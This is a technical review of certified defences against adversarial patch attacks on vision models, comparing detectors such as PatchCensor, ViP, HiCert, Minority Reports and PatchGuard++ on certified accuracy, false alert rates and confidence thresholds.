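| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 64 pixels | 8.2% | 48 pixels | 4.6% | 144 |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 90 pixels | 16.1% | 80 pixels | 12.8% | 100 |
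| 112 pixels | 25.0% | 130 pixels | 33.7% | 128 pixels | 32.7% | 49 |

From the first row to the last, the patch's area grows 49-fold, but the area each of the 36 masks covers grows less than sevenfold. This is because a mask has to be many times the size of a small patch but only slightly larger than a large one. The slower growth in mask area helps explain why certified accuracy falls much more slowly than the patch area rises.

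A larger mask is more likely to hide the feature that identifies an object. Zhou and colleagues found two typical failures among the ImageNet images that were hardest to certify. In a photograph of a combination lock, a mask over the dial made the lock look like an ordinary padlock, and the classifier labeled it as one with 95% confidence. In a photograph of a flagpole beside a church, a mask over the flag changed the label to "church". Both labels are reasonable for what remains visible, so a better classifier would not necessarily remove the disagreement.

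A certificate for one patch size also holds for all smaller patches, because any mask that covers the larger square covers everything inside it. A detector designed for 32-pixel patches therefore protects its certified images against 10-pixel patches, though it may certify fewer images than a detector designed for 10-pixel patches.

### Certified accuracy across patch sizes

Huang and colleagues tested PatchCensor with patches covering 0.5% (0.4% in their text) to 25% of the image. The table shows results without extra training on masked images. Food-101 is a set of food photographs in 101 classes. The final column, the certified ratio on ImageNet, uses the changed-label target.

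| Patch's share of the image | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Food-101 | ImageNet | ImageNet, certified ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94.6% | 70.3% | 77.1% | 72.0% | 80.3% |
| 2.0% | 90.1% | 40.9% | 72.3% | 67.2% | 73.5% |
| 4.6% | 84.1% | 26.0% | 66.6% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| 8.2% | 76.2% | 18.4% | 60.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% |
| 12.8% | 67.4% | 12.5% | 52.8% | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| 18.4% | 58.9% | 9.0% | 44.9% | 44.1% | 46.7% |
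| 25.0% | 48.5% | 6.7% | 36.6% | 37.1% | 39.1% |

On ImageNet, PatchCensor still certifies more than a third of images when the patch covers a quarter of the image. The gap between the last two columns shrinks from 8.3 points to 2.0 because large masks make unanimous answers less common, whether wrong or correct.

Certified accuracy falls most steeply on traffic signs as patches grow, although the classifier labels 97.4% of the signs correctly without masks. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a sign fills most of the picture, so nearly every mask hides part of it. Further training on images with missing squares raised certified accuracy on the signs from 40.9% to 70.3% for 2% patches, and from 6.7% to 28.3% for 25% patches. On Food-101, the same kind of training lowered certified accuracy for small patches and raised it for the largest. The effect of patch size therefore depends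 on training as well as on the detector.

The ranking of two detectors can depend on patch size. Huang and colleagues compared PatchCensor with a version of Minority Reports adapted to use the same number of masks and a ResNet-50 classifier, an older type of network. After further training on CIFAR-10, PatchCensor had the higher certified accuracy for 2% patches, at 92.8% against 86.8%, but the adapted Minority Reports was ahead for 25% patches, at 65.6% against 55.9%.

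The HiCert paper contains a similar sweep of patch sizes, from 16 to 112 pixels in steps of 16, on three datasets and three classifiers. Zhou and colleagues plot each result as a share of the same detector's certified accuracy at 16 pixels, so the plotted values must be converted to get certified accuracies. The conversion below is for ImageNet with a masked autoencoder (MAE), a vision transformer first trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

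| Detector | Certified accuracy at 16 pixels | Share kept at 112 pixels | Certified accuracy at 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict agreement | 71.7% | 65.6% | 47.0% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 45.1% | 48.3% | 21.8% |

PatchGuard++ loses more certified accuracy as patches grow because it certifies an image only if every masked prediction is both correct and confident, and a large mask can lower the confidence without changing the label. HiCert keeps more than 90% of its starting certified accuracy, but it can do so by certifying images on which it raises an alert.

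The classifier also affects how much certified accuracy falls as patches grow. Li and colleagues compared three vision transformers under the same masks, from the smallest patches to those covering a quarter of the image. Over that range, the original PatchCensor classifier kept 52% of its certified accuracy. DeiT, which was trained on more heavily altered images, kept 65%, and the MAE kept 69%. The MAE's training resembles the task of labelling a masked image, which probably explains much of its advantage.

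ScaleCert's results cover a narrower range. On ImageNet, Han and colleagues report that its certified accuracy drops from 60.4% for patches covering 1% of the image to 42.7% for patches covering 8%. They report 36.3% and 22.2% for PatchGuard++ at the same sizes.

### Other shapes and two patches

A certificate for a square patch covers any shape that fits inside the square, such as a disc, but not every shape with the same area. A 22×22 square and a 4×125 strip each cover about 1% of a 224×224 image, but the strip does not fit under a 64×64 mask.

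Band-shaped masks can cover long strips. Li and colleagues tested masks as tall as the image, which need to move only from left to right. For patches up to 33 pixels wide, 12 bands replace 144 square masks. Each band hides 21% of the image, compared with 4.6% for a square mask, yet ViP's certified accuracy falls only from 74.6% to 70.6%, perhaps because far fewer predictions have to agree. Li and colleagues introduced the bands to save time and report the results for square patches, but the same proof holds for a patch of any height because each band covers its columns from top to bottom.

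Two patches are harder because the attacker can place them far apart. Li and colleagues gave the first guarantee for this case with a mask that wraps around the image, so any part that extends past the right edge reappears on the left, and likewise for top and bottom. The 14 grid squares in each direction then form a ring, on which the starting points of two patches are never more than seven squares apart by the shorter route. If each patch touches at most *k* squares in each direction, a wrapped mask *k* + 7 squares wide and high can always cover both.

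However, the mask is very large. Two patches of up to 17×17 pixels each require a mask covering 9×9 squares, or 41% of the image. At the largest size tested, where each patch can touch 6×6 squares, the mask hides 86%.

| Squares each patch can touch | Share of the image hidden | Certified accuracy, ViP with MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 41% | 42.0% |
| 3×3 | 51% | 33.3% |
| 4×4 | 62% | 23.9% |
| 5×5 | 73% | 14.1% |
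| 6×6 | 86% | 4.8% |

Total patch area does not fully describe an attack, as the first row shows. Two 17×17 patches contain 578 pixels and a single 24×24 patch contains 576, but ViP's certified accuracy is 42.0% against the two patches and 74.6% against the single patch.

The alternative is to apply two ordinary masks to each copy. This hides much less of the image but needs a copy for every pair of positions. With PatchCensor's 169 masks for the smallest patches, this would take 14,365 copies per image, compared with 196 for the wrapped mask. Huang and colleagues left multiple patches to future work for this reason. With only 36 masks the number of copies is manageable, and Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert this way on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a total patch area of 1%. Certified accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.0% for one square to 81.1% for one rectangle of any proportions and 80.2%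 for two squares, but the false alert rate rose from 47.1% to 55.6% and 61.2%, respectively.

### Why 1%, 2% and 2.4% need separate columns

Detectors that mask whole squares have certified accuracies that change in steps as the patch grows. In ViP, every patch from 18 to 33 pixels wide requires the same masks, and the next step runs from 34 to 49 pixels. Li and colleagues therefore report the same certified accuracy, 74.56%, for patches covering 1% and 2% of the image, which are 24 and 32 pixels wide. A 2.4% patch is only slightly larger, but at 35 pixels wide it falls into the next step.

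The table gives certified accuracies at the three patch sizes. Where a paper did not test a size, the figure comes from the step that size falls in.

| Detector and dataset | 1% (24 pixels) | 2% (32 pixels) | 2.4% (35 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCert, ImageNet | 60.4% | 55.4% | not reported |
| PatchCensor, ImageNet | 67.2% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| ViP, ImageNet | 74.6% | 74.6% | 70.9% |
| PatchCensor, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 84.1% |

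On ImageNet, PatchCensor's certified accuracy is 6.8 points higher than ScaleCert's for patches covering 1% of the image and 11.8 points higher for 2% patches. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the patch by 0.4% of the image lowers PatchCensor's certified accuracy by six points. Huang and colleagues report the same 84.1% for 2.4% patches and for patches almost twice as large, at 4.6%.

Patch size also tends to vary with the dataset, which makes figures for different patch sizes harder to compare. Figures for 2.4% patches usually come from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and those for 1% or 2% patches from ImageNet. Han and colleagues list PatchGuard++ at 74.1% for 2.4% patches on CIFAR-10 and at 33.9% for 2% patches on ImageNet. The figure is higher for the larger patch because distinguishing ten classes is much easier than distinguishing 1,000.

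For the same dataset, classifier and mask set, an image certified against 2.4% patches is also certified against 2% patches, so certified accuracy at 2.4% is a lower bound on certified accuracy at 2%. The reverse does not hold, because an image certified against 2% patches may not be certified against larger ones.

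## The false alert rate and how it follows from the other figures

Certified detection guarantees an alert on harmful patched images but sets no limit on alerts for clean ones. The false alert rate measures how often a detector alerts on correctly labelled clean images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) contrasts a guarantee that every attack up to a given strength triggers an alert, which comes with some alerts on clean images, with a guarantee that every flagged image is an attack, which comes with some missed attacks. Masking detectors guard against missed attacks, so they produce some false alerts. For the strict agreement detector, readers can calculate the false alert rate from raw clean accuracy and certified accuracy.

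### The choice of denominator

A clean image can have a correct or a wrong label, and it can trigger an alert or not. Zhou and colleagues counted all four combinations for the strict agreement detector on ImageNet, with 36 masks and patches covering 2% of the image. Their percentages are converted below to numbers per 1,000 clean images.

| | No alert | Alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 693 | 132 | 825 |
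| Wrong label | 66 | 109 | 175 |
| Total | 759 | 241 | 1,000 |

At least three percentages calculated from this table could pass for a false alert rate.

| What the percentage counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on correctly labelled images, out of correctly labelled images | 132 / 825 | 16.0% |
| Alerts on correctly labelled images, out of all images | 132 / 1,000 | 13.2% |
| All alerts, out of all images | 241 / 1,000 | 24.1% |

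Zhou and colleagues report the 16.0% as the false alert ratio. The 13.2% is the difference between raw clean accuracy (82.5%) and clean accuracy without false alert (69.3%). The 24.1% is an estimate of how often the detector would interrupt a system that sees only harmless images. All three figures describe the same detector on the same images, but the highest is almost twice the lowest.

The choice matters less when the classifier is rarely wrong. On German traffic signs, where raw clean accuracy is 97.5% and certified accuracy is 74.3%, the strict agreement detector alerts on 23.8% of correctly labelled images. Those images make up 23.2% of the total, and alerts on mislabelled images can add at most 2.5 percentage points.

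### Whether an alert on a mislabelled image is false

The 109 alerts on mislabelled images are hard to classify. These images contain no patch, so the alerts are false warnings about patches. But the labels are wrong, so a system that withholds the labels avoids errors.

McCoyd and colleagues count all alerts on clean images as false positives. Huang and colleagues compare PatchCensor's alerts to the "reject option" of some classifiers, which give no answer when they are likely to be wrong. Rejecting an input helps when there is a fallback, such as a human driver who can take over from a driving assistant. Zhou and colleagues go further and treat a missing alert on a mislabelled clean image as a fault. The share of mislabelled clean images with no alert, which they call the false silent ratio, is 37.9% for the strict agreement detector on ImageNet.

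The definition of certified detection can settle whether an alert on a mislabelled clean image counts as an error. An attacker may set the pixels under a patch to any values, including the ones they already have, so the set of patched versions of an image includes the image itself. If the detector must catch every patched version that gets a wrong label, it can certify a mislabelled clean image only if it also alerts on that image, so the alert cannot count as an error. If the detector must catch only the versions whose label has changed, the definition does not require the alert, because the clean image's label has not changed.

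The alerts help to find mistakes. The strict agreement detector alerts on 62% of the mislabelled ImageNet images but only 16% of the correctly labelled ones. Among clean images, 45% of those with an alert are mislabelled, compared with 9% of those without one. An alert is still weak evidence that a particular label is wrong, because more than half of the alerts are on correctly labelled images.

A rate that counts only correctly labelled images omits these 109 alerts. If a paper also reports the share of all clean images that trigger an alert, here 24.1%, readers can judge the detector by either measure.

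### The identity for the strict agreement detector

Take a clean image *x* that the classifier labels correctly, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*.

1. The strict agreement detector raises no alert exactly when *f*(*x*ₘ) = *f*(*x*) for every mask *m*.
2. Because *f*(*x*) = *y*, this is the same as *f*(*x*ₘ) = *y* for every mask.
3. That is the condition for a certificate.

A correctly labelled clean image therefore triggers no alert exactly when it has a certificate. Counting these images over a test set gives

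clean accuracy without false alert = certified accuracy,

and, since clean accuracy without false alert is raw clean accuracy times one minus the false alert rate,

false alert rate = 1 − certified accuracy / raw clean accuracy.

For the ImageNet results above, this gives 1 − 69.3/82.5 = 16.0%, the rate that Zhou and colleagues report. They also divided the four groups by whether each image had a certificate. As the identity requires, every correctly labelled image had either a certificate or an alert, and none had both. The identity follows from the definitions assumed here, so this agreement confirms only that the reported figures use those definitions.

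The identity also holds for PatchCensor and ViP, because their changed-label target matters only for mislabelled images. Readers can therefore work out false alert rates that the papers do not state. ViP's raw clean accuracy of 83.66% and certified accuracy of 74.56% on ImageNet give a false alert rate of 10.9%. After further training on masked images, PatchCensor's raw clean accuracy of 82.73% and certified accuracy of 69.41% give a rate of 16.1%.

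Working out how many mislabelled images trigger an alert requires the certified ratio under the changed-label target as well as these two accuracies. For these detectors, that ratio is the share of all clean images without an alert. PatchCensor's is 75.92%, so it alerts on 24.1% of clean images. Zhou and colleagues' detector alerts on the same share, although the classifiers and masks differ.

The formula requires raw clean accuracy and gives a wrong result if the clean figure already counts alerts as failures. For example, the figures for ViP on Xiang's leaderboard would give a false alert rate of zero. The clean and certified accuracy must come from the same classifier, test images and mask set. The formula fails for detectors with a confidence threshold, because their condition for raising no alert differs from their condition for a certificate.

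### False alerts as patches grow

The identity converts tables of certified accuracy by patch size into tables of false alert rates. The rates below come from Huang and colleagues' results for PatchCensor without further training on masked images.

| Patch's share of the image | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.2% | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.0% |
| 2.0% | 8.7% | 58.0% | 16.4% | 17.8% |
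| 8.2% | 22.8% | 81.1% | 30.6% | 31.1% |
| 25.0% | 50.9% | 93.1% | 57.7% | 54.6% |

The raw clean accuracies behind these rates do not change with patch size, so they do not show that preparing for larger patches causes more false alerts. On ImageNet, a defender who wants certificates against patches covering a quarter of the image must accept alerts on more than half of the correctly labelled clean images. The detector raises these alerts even if no one attacks, because the masks depend on the largest patch the defender allows for.

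For a fixed classifier, a strict agreement detector has no trade-off between certificates and false alerts. If better masks raise the number of certified images from 693 to 703 per 1,000, false alerts fall from 132 to 122.

If the classifier changes too, the false alert rate can improve for a bad reason. Huang and colleagues tested their adapted version of Minority Reports on ImageNet before and after further training on masked images. The table shows the results for 2% patches, and its last three rows are calculated from their figures.

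| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw clean accuracy | 80.6% | 75.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| False alert rate | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Alerts, out of all images | 39.8% | 37.0% |
| Wrong label and no alert, out of all images | 4.2% | 6.7% |

The false alert rate fell by five percentage points, mainly because the classifier labelled fewer images correctly, which shrank the denominator. The detector gave a correct label without an alert on almost the same share of images as before, but the share with a wrong label and no alert rose by more than half.

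### Why clean images trigger alerts

The strict agreement detector raises a false alert when the classifier labels the whole image correctly but mislabels at least one masked copy. Zhou and colleagues' photographs of the combination lock and the flagpole illustrate two common causes.

In some images, the mask hides the detail that determines the class, such as the lock's dial. A 64×64 mask covers four times the area of the 32×32 patch it guards against, so the attacker cannot alter most of what it hides. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future detectors could use this genuine content.

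Other images contain two objects from different classes, such as the flagpole and the church beside it. When a mask covered the flag, the classifier chose "church" with 96% confidence. This counts as an error because ImageNet gives each picture only one label. Zhou and colleagues propose certification for classifiers that can give one picture several labels.

Such confident errors are rare. HiCert withholds a certificate when a wrong masked prediction has a confidence at or above HiCert's threshold, so its results show how confident the classifier was in the wrong labels that caused the strict agreement detector's 132 false alerts. In 86 of those cases, every wrong masked prediction had a confidence below 50%, and in 127 cases every one was below 80%. Only about one of the 132 cases had a wrong masked prediction with a confidence of 90% or more, as the lock and the church did.

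Most false alerts therefore seem to come from images on which the classifier has low confidence, so that hiding a small area can change the label. However, the classifier often has low confidence even when its labels are correct. Of the 693 images it labelled correctly under every mask, it stayed above 90% confidence throughout on only 137.

A mask can also cause errors because the classifier wasn't trained on masked images. Saxena and colleagues trained traffic sign classifiers on masked images and tested them with the recovery method PatchCleanser. The share of certified signs rose from 1.7% to 53.5% for one network and from 4.8% to 60.0% for another, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The masks hid the same amount of each sign before and after this training, so missing information cannot explain most of the earlier failures. The researchers ran each training only once and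 tested on 2,000 signs, but the gains are far too large to be sampling error.

In detection too, the further training that raised PatchCensor's certified accuracy on traffic signs cut its false alert rate for 2% patches from 58.0% to 27.6%.

The size of the object also affects the false alert rate. When Huang and colleagues shrank the CIFAR-10 pictures, PatchCensor's alerts tripled. The masks stayed the same size, so each one could hide a larger part of the object.

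### False alerts in object detection

Object detectors find the objects in a picture and draw a labelled box around each one. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) defends them against patches that keep an object, such as a pedestrian in front of a car, from being detected. It runs an ordinary object detector alongside a second network that is harder for a small patch to fool and that marks where objects seem to be. If the second network marks a cluster of points that no box accounts for, DetectorGuard raises an alert. If the ordinary detector draws a box where the second network marks nothing, DetectorGuard accepts the box.

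Xiang and Mittal define the false alert rate as the percentage of clean images that trigger an alert. They count every clean image, even those in which the ordinary detector missed objects. The denominator used for classification would not apply directly, because an image with several objects has no single correct label. When they measure precision and recall, they count every object in an image with a false alert as missed, much as clean accuracy without false alert counts such an image as a failure.

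The false alert rate also depends on how confident the ordinary detector must be to draw a box. A higher threshold leaves more of the second network's marks unexplained, so alerts become more frequent. Xiang and Mittal therefore report the rate at a fixed clean recall, the share of objects found in clean images. They use 80% for PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs) and KITTI (driving scenes), and 60% for MS COCO, whose everyday photographs are harder.

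The next table shows these rates for two ordinary detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. It also gives certified recall with YOLOv4, the share of objects for which at least a detection or an alert is provably guaranteed despite a 32×32 patch. The patch covers about 0.6% of the image.

| Dataset | False alert rate, YOLOv4 | False alert rate, Faster R-CNN | Certified recall, patch far from the object | Certified recall, patch on the object |
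|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 4.0% | 2.9% | 24.6% | 7.5% |
| MS COCO | 1.6% | 0.9% | 10.1% | 1.9% |
| KITTI | 1.7% | 1.4% | 30.6% | 2.1% |

DetectorGuard raises few false alerts even though it certifies few objects, which a strict agreement detector cannot do. A strict agreement detector with a certified accuracy of 25% would alert on every correctly labelled image outside that 25%. DetectorGuard raises no alert on most images, including many whose objects have no certificate. No simple formula relates its false alert rate to its certified recall, because the first is a share of images and the second is a share of objects.

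Lowering the score at which the second network marks an object raises certified recall but also causes more false alerts. For PASCAL VOC, Xiang and Mittal set this score so that the false alert rate would stay below 1% with a hypothetical ordinary detector that makes no mistakes on clean images.

### False alerts in segmentation

Segmentation networks label every pixel of an image, for example as road, building or sky. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) applies the strict agreement rule to each pixel separately. Its method, Demasked Smoothing, masks a full-height column or full-width row of the image, uses another network to fill in the missing content, and segments the result. It repeats this for every mask position and raises an alert on each pixel whose label ever differs from its label in the original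 segmentation.

The paper's problem statement defines the false alert ratio as the fraction of pixels with a false alert, but its metrics section defines it as the fraction of correctly classified pixels with an alert. Every correctly classified pixel either has a certificate or triggers an alert, so if both groups are measured as fractions of all pixels, the two fractions must add up to the network's pixel accuracy. That accuracy cannot depend on the masks, because the method leaves the original segmentation unchanged. Checking whether the printed figures add up this way shows which definition they follow.

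On ADE20K, a set of pictures labelled with 150 classes, 63.55% of pixels are correct and certified with column masks, and 58.34% with row masks. The reported false alert ratios are 20.04% and 25.24%. Adding each ratio to the corresponding certified share gives 83.59% and 83.58%, so the ratios are almost certainly shares of all pixels. If they were shares of correctly labelled pixels, the same segmentation would have an accuracy of 79.5% with column masks and 78.0% with row masks.

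The last column of the table converts the printed ratios for patches covering 1% of the image. COCO-Stuff-10K is a set of images labelled with 171 classes, and BEiT-B and PSPNet are segmentation networks.

| Dataset and network | Masks | Correct and certified | False alerts, out of all pixels | False alerts, out of correct pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, BEiT-B | columns | 63.6% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
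| ADE20K, BEiT-B | rows | 58.3% | 25.2% | 30.2% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | columns | 47.1% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | rows | 42.8% | 25.7% | 37.6% |

With column masks, the printed ratios for the two datasets differ by just over one percentage point. As a share of correctly labelled pixels, false alerts are seven points higher on COCO-Stuff-10K, where the network labels 68.5% of pixels correctly. Zhou and colleagues cite this paper as the source of their false alert ratio, but they divide by correctly labelled images. Their 16.0% for ImageNet therefore corresponds to the 24.0% in the table, not the printed 20.0%.

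Yatsura and colleagues also tested how much the filled-in content helps. On 200 ADE20K pictures, replacing it with plain black columns cut the share of correct and certified pixels from 62.9% to 21.2%. The original segmentation was the same in both tests, so the false alert rate rose by the same 41.7 points. The network labelled the black column as a separate object.

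## Confidence thresholds and the trade between false alerts and certificates

For a given classifier and mask set, the strict agreement detector has a fixed false alert rate. A threshold τ on confidence, the score between 0 and 1 that the classifier gives to a label, makes the rate adjustable. When checking for disagreement, the detector ignores masked predictions with confidence below τ. This makes false alerts rarer because fewer predictions are left to disagree. It also makes certificates rarer because the detector may ignore the one prediction that the attacker cannot influence.

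Each value of τ gives a clean accuracy and a certified accuracy, and this pair is called an operating point. A detector's operating points form its trade-off curve. Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ introduced such thresholds to patch detection. As in both papers, "clean accuracy" below means the share of clean images classified correctly without a false alert.

### What abstention does to a single image

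PatchGuard++ has the simpler rule. It alerts if any masked prediction differs from the label predicted for the whole image and has confidence above τ. It certifies an image if every masked prediction is correct with confidence above τ. For a clean image that the classifier labels correctly, each masked prediction falls into one of four cases, depending on whether it is correct and whether its confidence is above τ.

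| Masked prediction | Confidence above τ | Confidence below τ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | causes no alert, allows a certificate | causes no alert, rules out a certificate |
| Wrong | causes an alert, rules out a certificate | causes no alert, rules out a certificate |

Raising τ removes certificates from images whose masked predictions are all correct, and alerts from images with at least one wrong masked prediction. An image in the first group never triggers an alert, and it loses its certificate when τ reaches the lowest confidence among its masked predictions. An image in the second group never has a certificate, and it stops triggering an alert when τ reaches the highest confidence among its wrong masked predictions.

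Suppose all 36 masked predictions for image A are correct, with a lowest confidence of 0.65. For image B, 35 are correct and the wrong one has a confidence of 0.55.

| τ | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certificate | false alert |
| 0.6 | certificate | no alert, no certificate |
| 0.7 | no alert, no certificate | no alert, no certificate |

For these two images, a threshold of 0.6 removes the false alert without losing any certificates. In a full test set, many correct predictions have lower confidence than some wrong ones, so a threshold high enough to remove most false alerts also removes certificates.

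At τ = 0 nothing abstains, and the detector becomes the strict agreement detector, with equal clean and certified accuracy. No other threshold gives a higher certified accuracy or a lower clean accuracy with the same classifier and mask set. (HiCert's threshold works the opposite way.)

### How Minority Reports turns predictions into votes

To detect patches of up to 5×5 pixels, McCoyd and colleagues apply the threshold to groups of neighbouring masks instead of single predictions.

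1. It moves a 7×7 mask over the image one pixel at a time. A 28×28 MNIST image has 22×22 = 484 mask positions, and a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has 26×26 = 676. For each masked copy, the classifier gives a confidence for all ten classes. The results form a prediction grid with one cell per mask position.
2. Each 3×3 block of neighbouring cells casts one vote. For every class, the detector takes the nine confidences in the block, drops the lowest and averages the other eight. If the average for a class reaches τ, the block votes for that class. Otherwise it abstains. MNIST images have 20×20 = 400 votes and CIFAR-10 images 24×24 = 576.
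3. If all the votes are for one class, the detector outputs that class. If two or more classes receive votes, it alerts.

The mask is two pixels wider than the patch, so it completely covers the patch at three positions along each axis. These nine positions form a block whose vote the attacker cannot influence.

Dropping the lowest score stops a single bad prediction from making a block abstain. If eight masked copies give the true class a confidence of 0.95 and the ninth gives it 0.10, the average of all nine is 0.86, so the block would abstain at τ = 0.9. Without the lowest score, the average is 0.95 and the block votes. An image can therefore have a certificate even if the classifier mislabels a few masked copies, which is impossible with the strict agreement detector.

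The certificate requires every block to vote for the true class, with no abstentions. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one block still votes for the true class. The detector then alerts if any other class also receives a vote, and otherwise outputs the true class.

This argument fails if even one block abstains. The attacker can place the patch where only the abstaining block hides it and try to turn all the other votes to one wrong class. If that works, no vote for the true class remains, and the detector outputs the wrong label without an alert.

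McCoyd and colleagues illustrate both effects with a clean MNIST digit that the classifier labels "3" under most masks and "5" under a cluster of them. In a simpler version of the detector, a block votes only if all nine of its labels agree. Both digits then receive votes, which causes a false alert. With averaging and τ = 0.9, the blocks in the cluster abstain and the detector outputs "3" without an alert, but a patch hidden by one of the abstaining blocks could now go undetected.

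### Published results for Minority Reports

McCoyd and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. They repeated each experiment with four random splits of the data, training on 90% of the images and testing on the other 5,000 or 6,000. Across the splits, the standard deviation was at most 0.8 percentage points for clean accuracy and 1.1 for certified accuracy.

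They trained each classifier, which they call the inner model, on images with a randomly placed square blanked out. An extra input marked the missing pixels. This training changed accuracy on whole images by no more than 0.3 points, but they found the defense "extremely ineffective" without it.

The first three columns of percentages below come from the paper. The next column, clean accuracy minus certified accuracy, is the share of images that the detector labels correctly without an alert but cannot certify because at least one block abstains. The last column estimates the false alert rate as one minus the ratio of clean accuracy to the inner model's accuracy on whole images.

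| Dataset | Inner model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct but uncertified | Estimated false alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.4% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 90.6% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 78.8% | 77.6% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| Fashion MNIST | 93.8% | 93.9% | 42.0% | 51.9% | −0.1% |
| Fashion MNIST | 93.8% | 93.0% | 69.4% | 23.6% | 0.9% |
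| Fashion MNIST | 93.8% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 1.1% | 9.0% |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 99.4% | 64.2% | 35.2% | 0.2% |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 99.0% | 75.8% | 23.2% | 0.6% |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The last column is only an estimate, as the impossible negative rate for Fashion MNIST shows. Minority Reports takes its label from the votes rather than from the whole image. The votes sometimes correct the inner model's mistake on the whole image, which raises clean accuracy and hides some false alerts. They can also replace a correct label with a wrong one, which counts as a false alert in this calculation. Rounding and variation between splits add errors of a few tenths of a point.

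McCoyd's dissertation, *Background and Occlusion Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Patches*, gives an independent figure for the first row, a false-positive rate of 0.2%, compared with the estimate of 0.1%. Alerts on images that the inner model mislabels could account for the difference, because they count as false positives but do not lower clean accuracy. The estimates are more dependable at the lowest thresholds, because the drop of 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 is far larger than these errors.

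Each point of clean accuracy given up gains much more certified accuracy at first than it does later. On CIFAR-10, moving from the first operating point to the second gains 18.3 points of certified accuracy and loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy, a ratio of about 10. The next move gains 15.5 points and loses 11.8, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio falls from about 30 to 2 on Fashion MNIST, and from about 29 to 5 on MNIST.

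For comparison, McCoyd and colleagues cite an earlier certified defense by Chiang and colleagues, which has a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.3% on CIFAR-10, and 92.9% and 62.0% on MNIST. Minority Reports scores higher on both measures at all its operating points, so its lead does not depend on the choice of threshold. However, the earlier defense guarantees a correct label, which is harder than guaranteeing an alert.

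Some images resist patches without any defense, so the certified shares also need a baseline. On the undefended Fashion MNIST classifier, the researchers' own attack with 5×5 patches succeeded on 50% of 300 images. The attack had to produce one particular label, chosen from those the classifier rated least likely, so an attack that only needed to produce any wrong label would probably succeed more often. At the highest clean accuracy, Minority Reports certifies 42.0% of Fashion MNIST images, fewer than the 50% that withstood this attack undefended, but its certificate rules out every attack within the threat model.

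### A gap in the proof at the edge of the image

In notes published with PatchCleanser's code, the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group (2021) points out that the Minority Reports proof fails for a patch in the corner of an image. Only the 7×7 mask in the top left corner completely hides a 5×5 patch there, because every other mask leaves the corner pixel visible. The attacker can therefore influence eight of the nine predictions in the nearest block.

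The same problem affects any patch less than two pixels from an edge. On a 32×32 image, nine masks hide the patch completely at only 24 of the 28 possible positions in each direction, so the proof covers 576 of the 784 patch positions and leaves out 208, or 27%.

The group proposes a repair that lets masks start two pixels outside the image. Doing this at all four edges gives 30×30 = 900 masked copies of a CIFAR-10 image and 784 votes, one for each patch position. The repaired certificate requires the original 576 votes and 208 more, so at the same threshold it cannot cover more images than the original. The certified accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits on the repaired detector's certified accuracy with the same classifiers.

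### How PatchGuard++ masks features

Minority Reports runs the classifier 676 times for each CIFAR-10 image, and a 224×224 image would need tens of thousands of runs. Larger steps reduce the number of runs but require very large masks to hide every patch under nine of them. McCoyd and colleagues give a mask width of *p* + 3*s* for a patch of width *p* and a step of *s*. With a 32-pixel patch and a 33-pixel step, the mask would be 131 pixels wide and hide 34% of the image. For the same patch and step, the strict agreement detector needs only a 64-pixel mask, which hides 8%.

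Xiang and Mittal avoid most of the repeated work by masking the network's intermediate results. PatchGuard++ uses BagNet-33, a network that first computes a grid of features, each of which depends on only a 33×33 region of the image. A small patch can therefore alter only a small block of features. If each feature depends on a region *r* pixels wide and neighbouring regions start *s* pixels apart, a patch of width *p* can affect at most

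*w* = ⌈(*p* + *r* − 1)/*s*⌉

features in each direction. For a 32-pixel patch, 33-pixel regions and a spacing of 8 pixels, this gives a block of 8×8 features.

PatchGuard++ computes the features once. It then blanks out each *w* × *w* block in turn and repeats only the final step, which turns features into a label. Xiang and Mittal estimate that Minority Reports needs 100 times as much computation on CIFAR-10. The drawback is that BagNet-33 is a weak classifier, with a raw clean accuracy of about 63% on ImageNet. (Zhou and colleagues later ran the same rule on a stronger one.)

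The proof is the same as for the strict agreement detector, except that it uses features instead of pixels and also accounts for confidence. When a mask covers all the altered features, the masked prediction has the same label and confidence as it does for the clean image. The certificate requires that confidence to be above τ, so the prediction counts, and any disagreement with it causes an alert.

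This argument fails if the certificate checks only the labels. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the classifier labels a clean photograph "ship" under every mask, but with a confidence of only 0.4 under the mask that covers the hull. An attacker puts a patch on the hull and makes the classifier label the unmasked image and every other masked copy "truck". The mask over the hull hides the patch, so the prediction for that copy is still "ship", but its confidence is below τ. The detector therefore ignores it and outputs "truck" without an alert.

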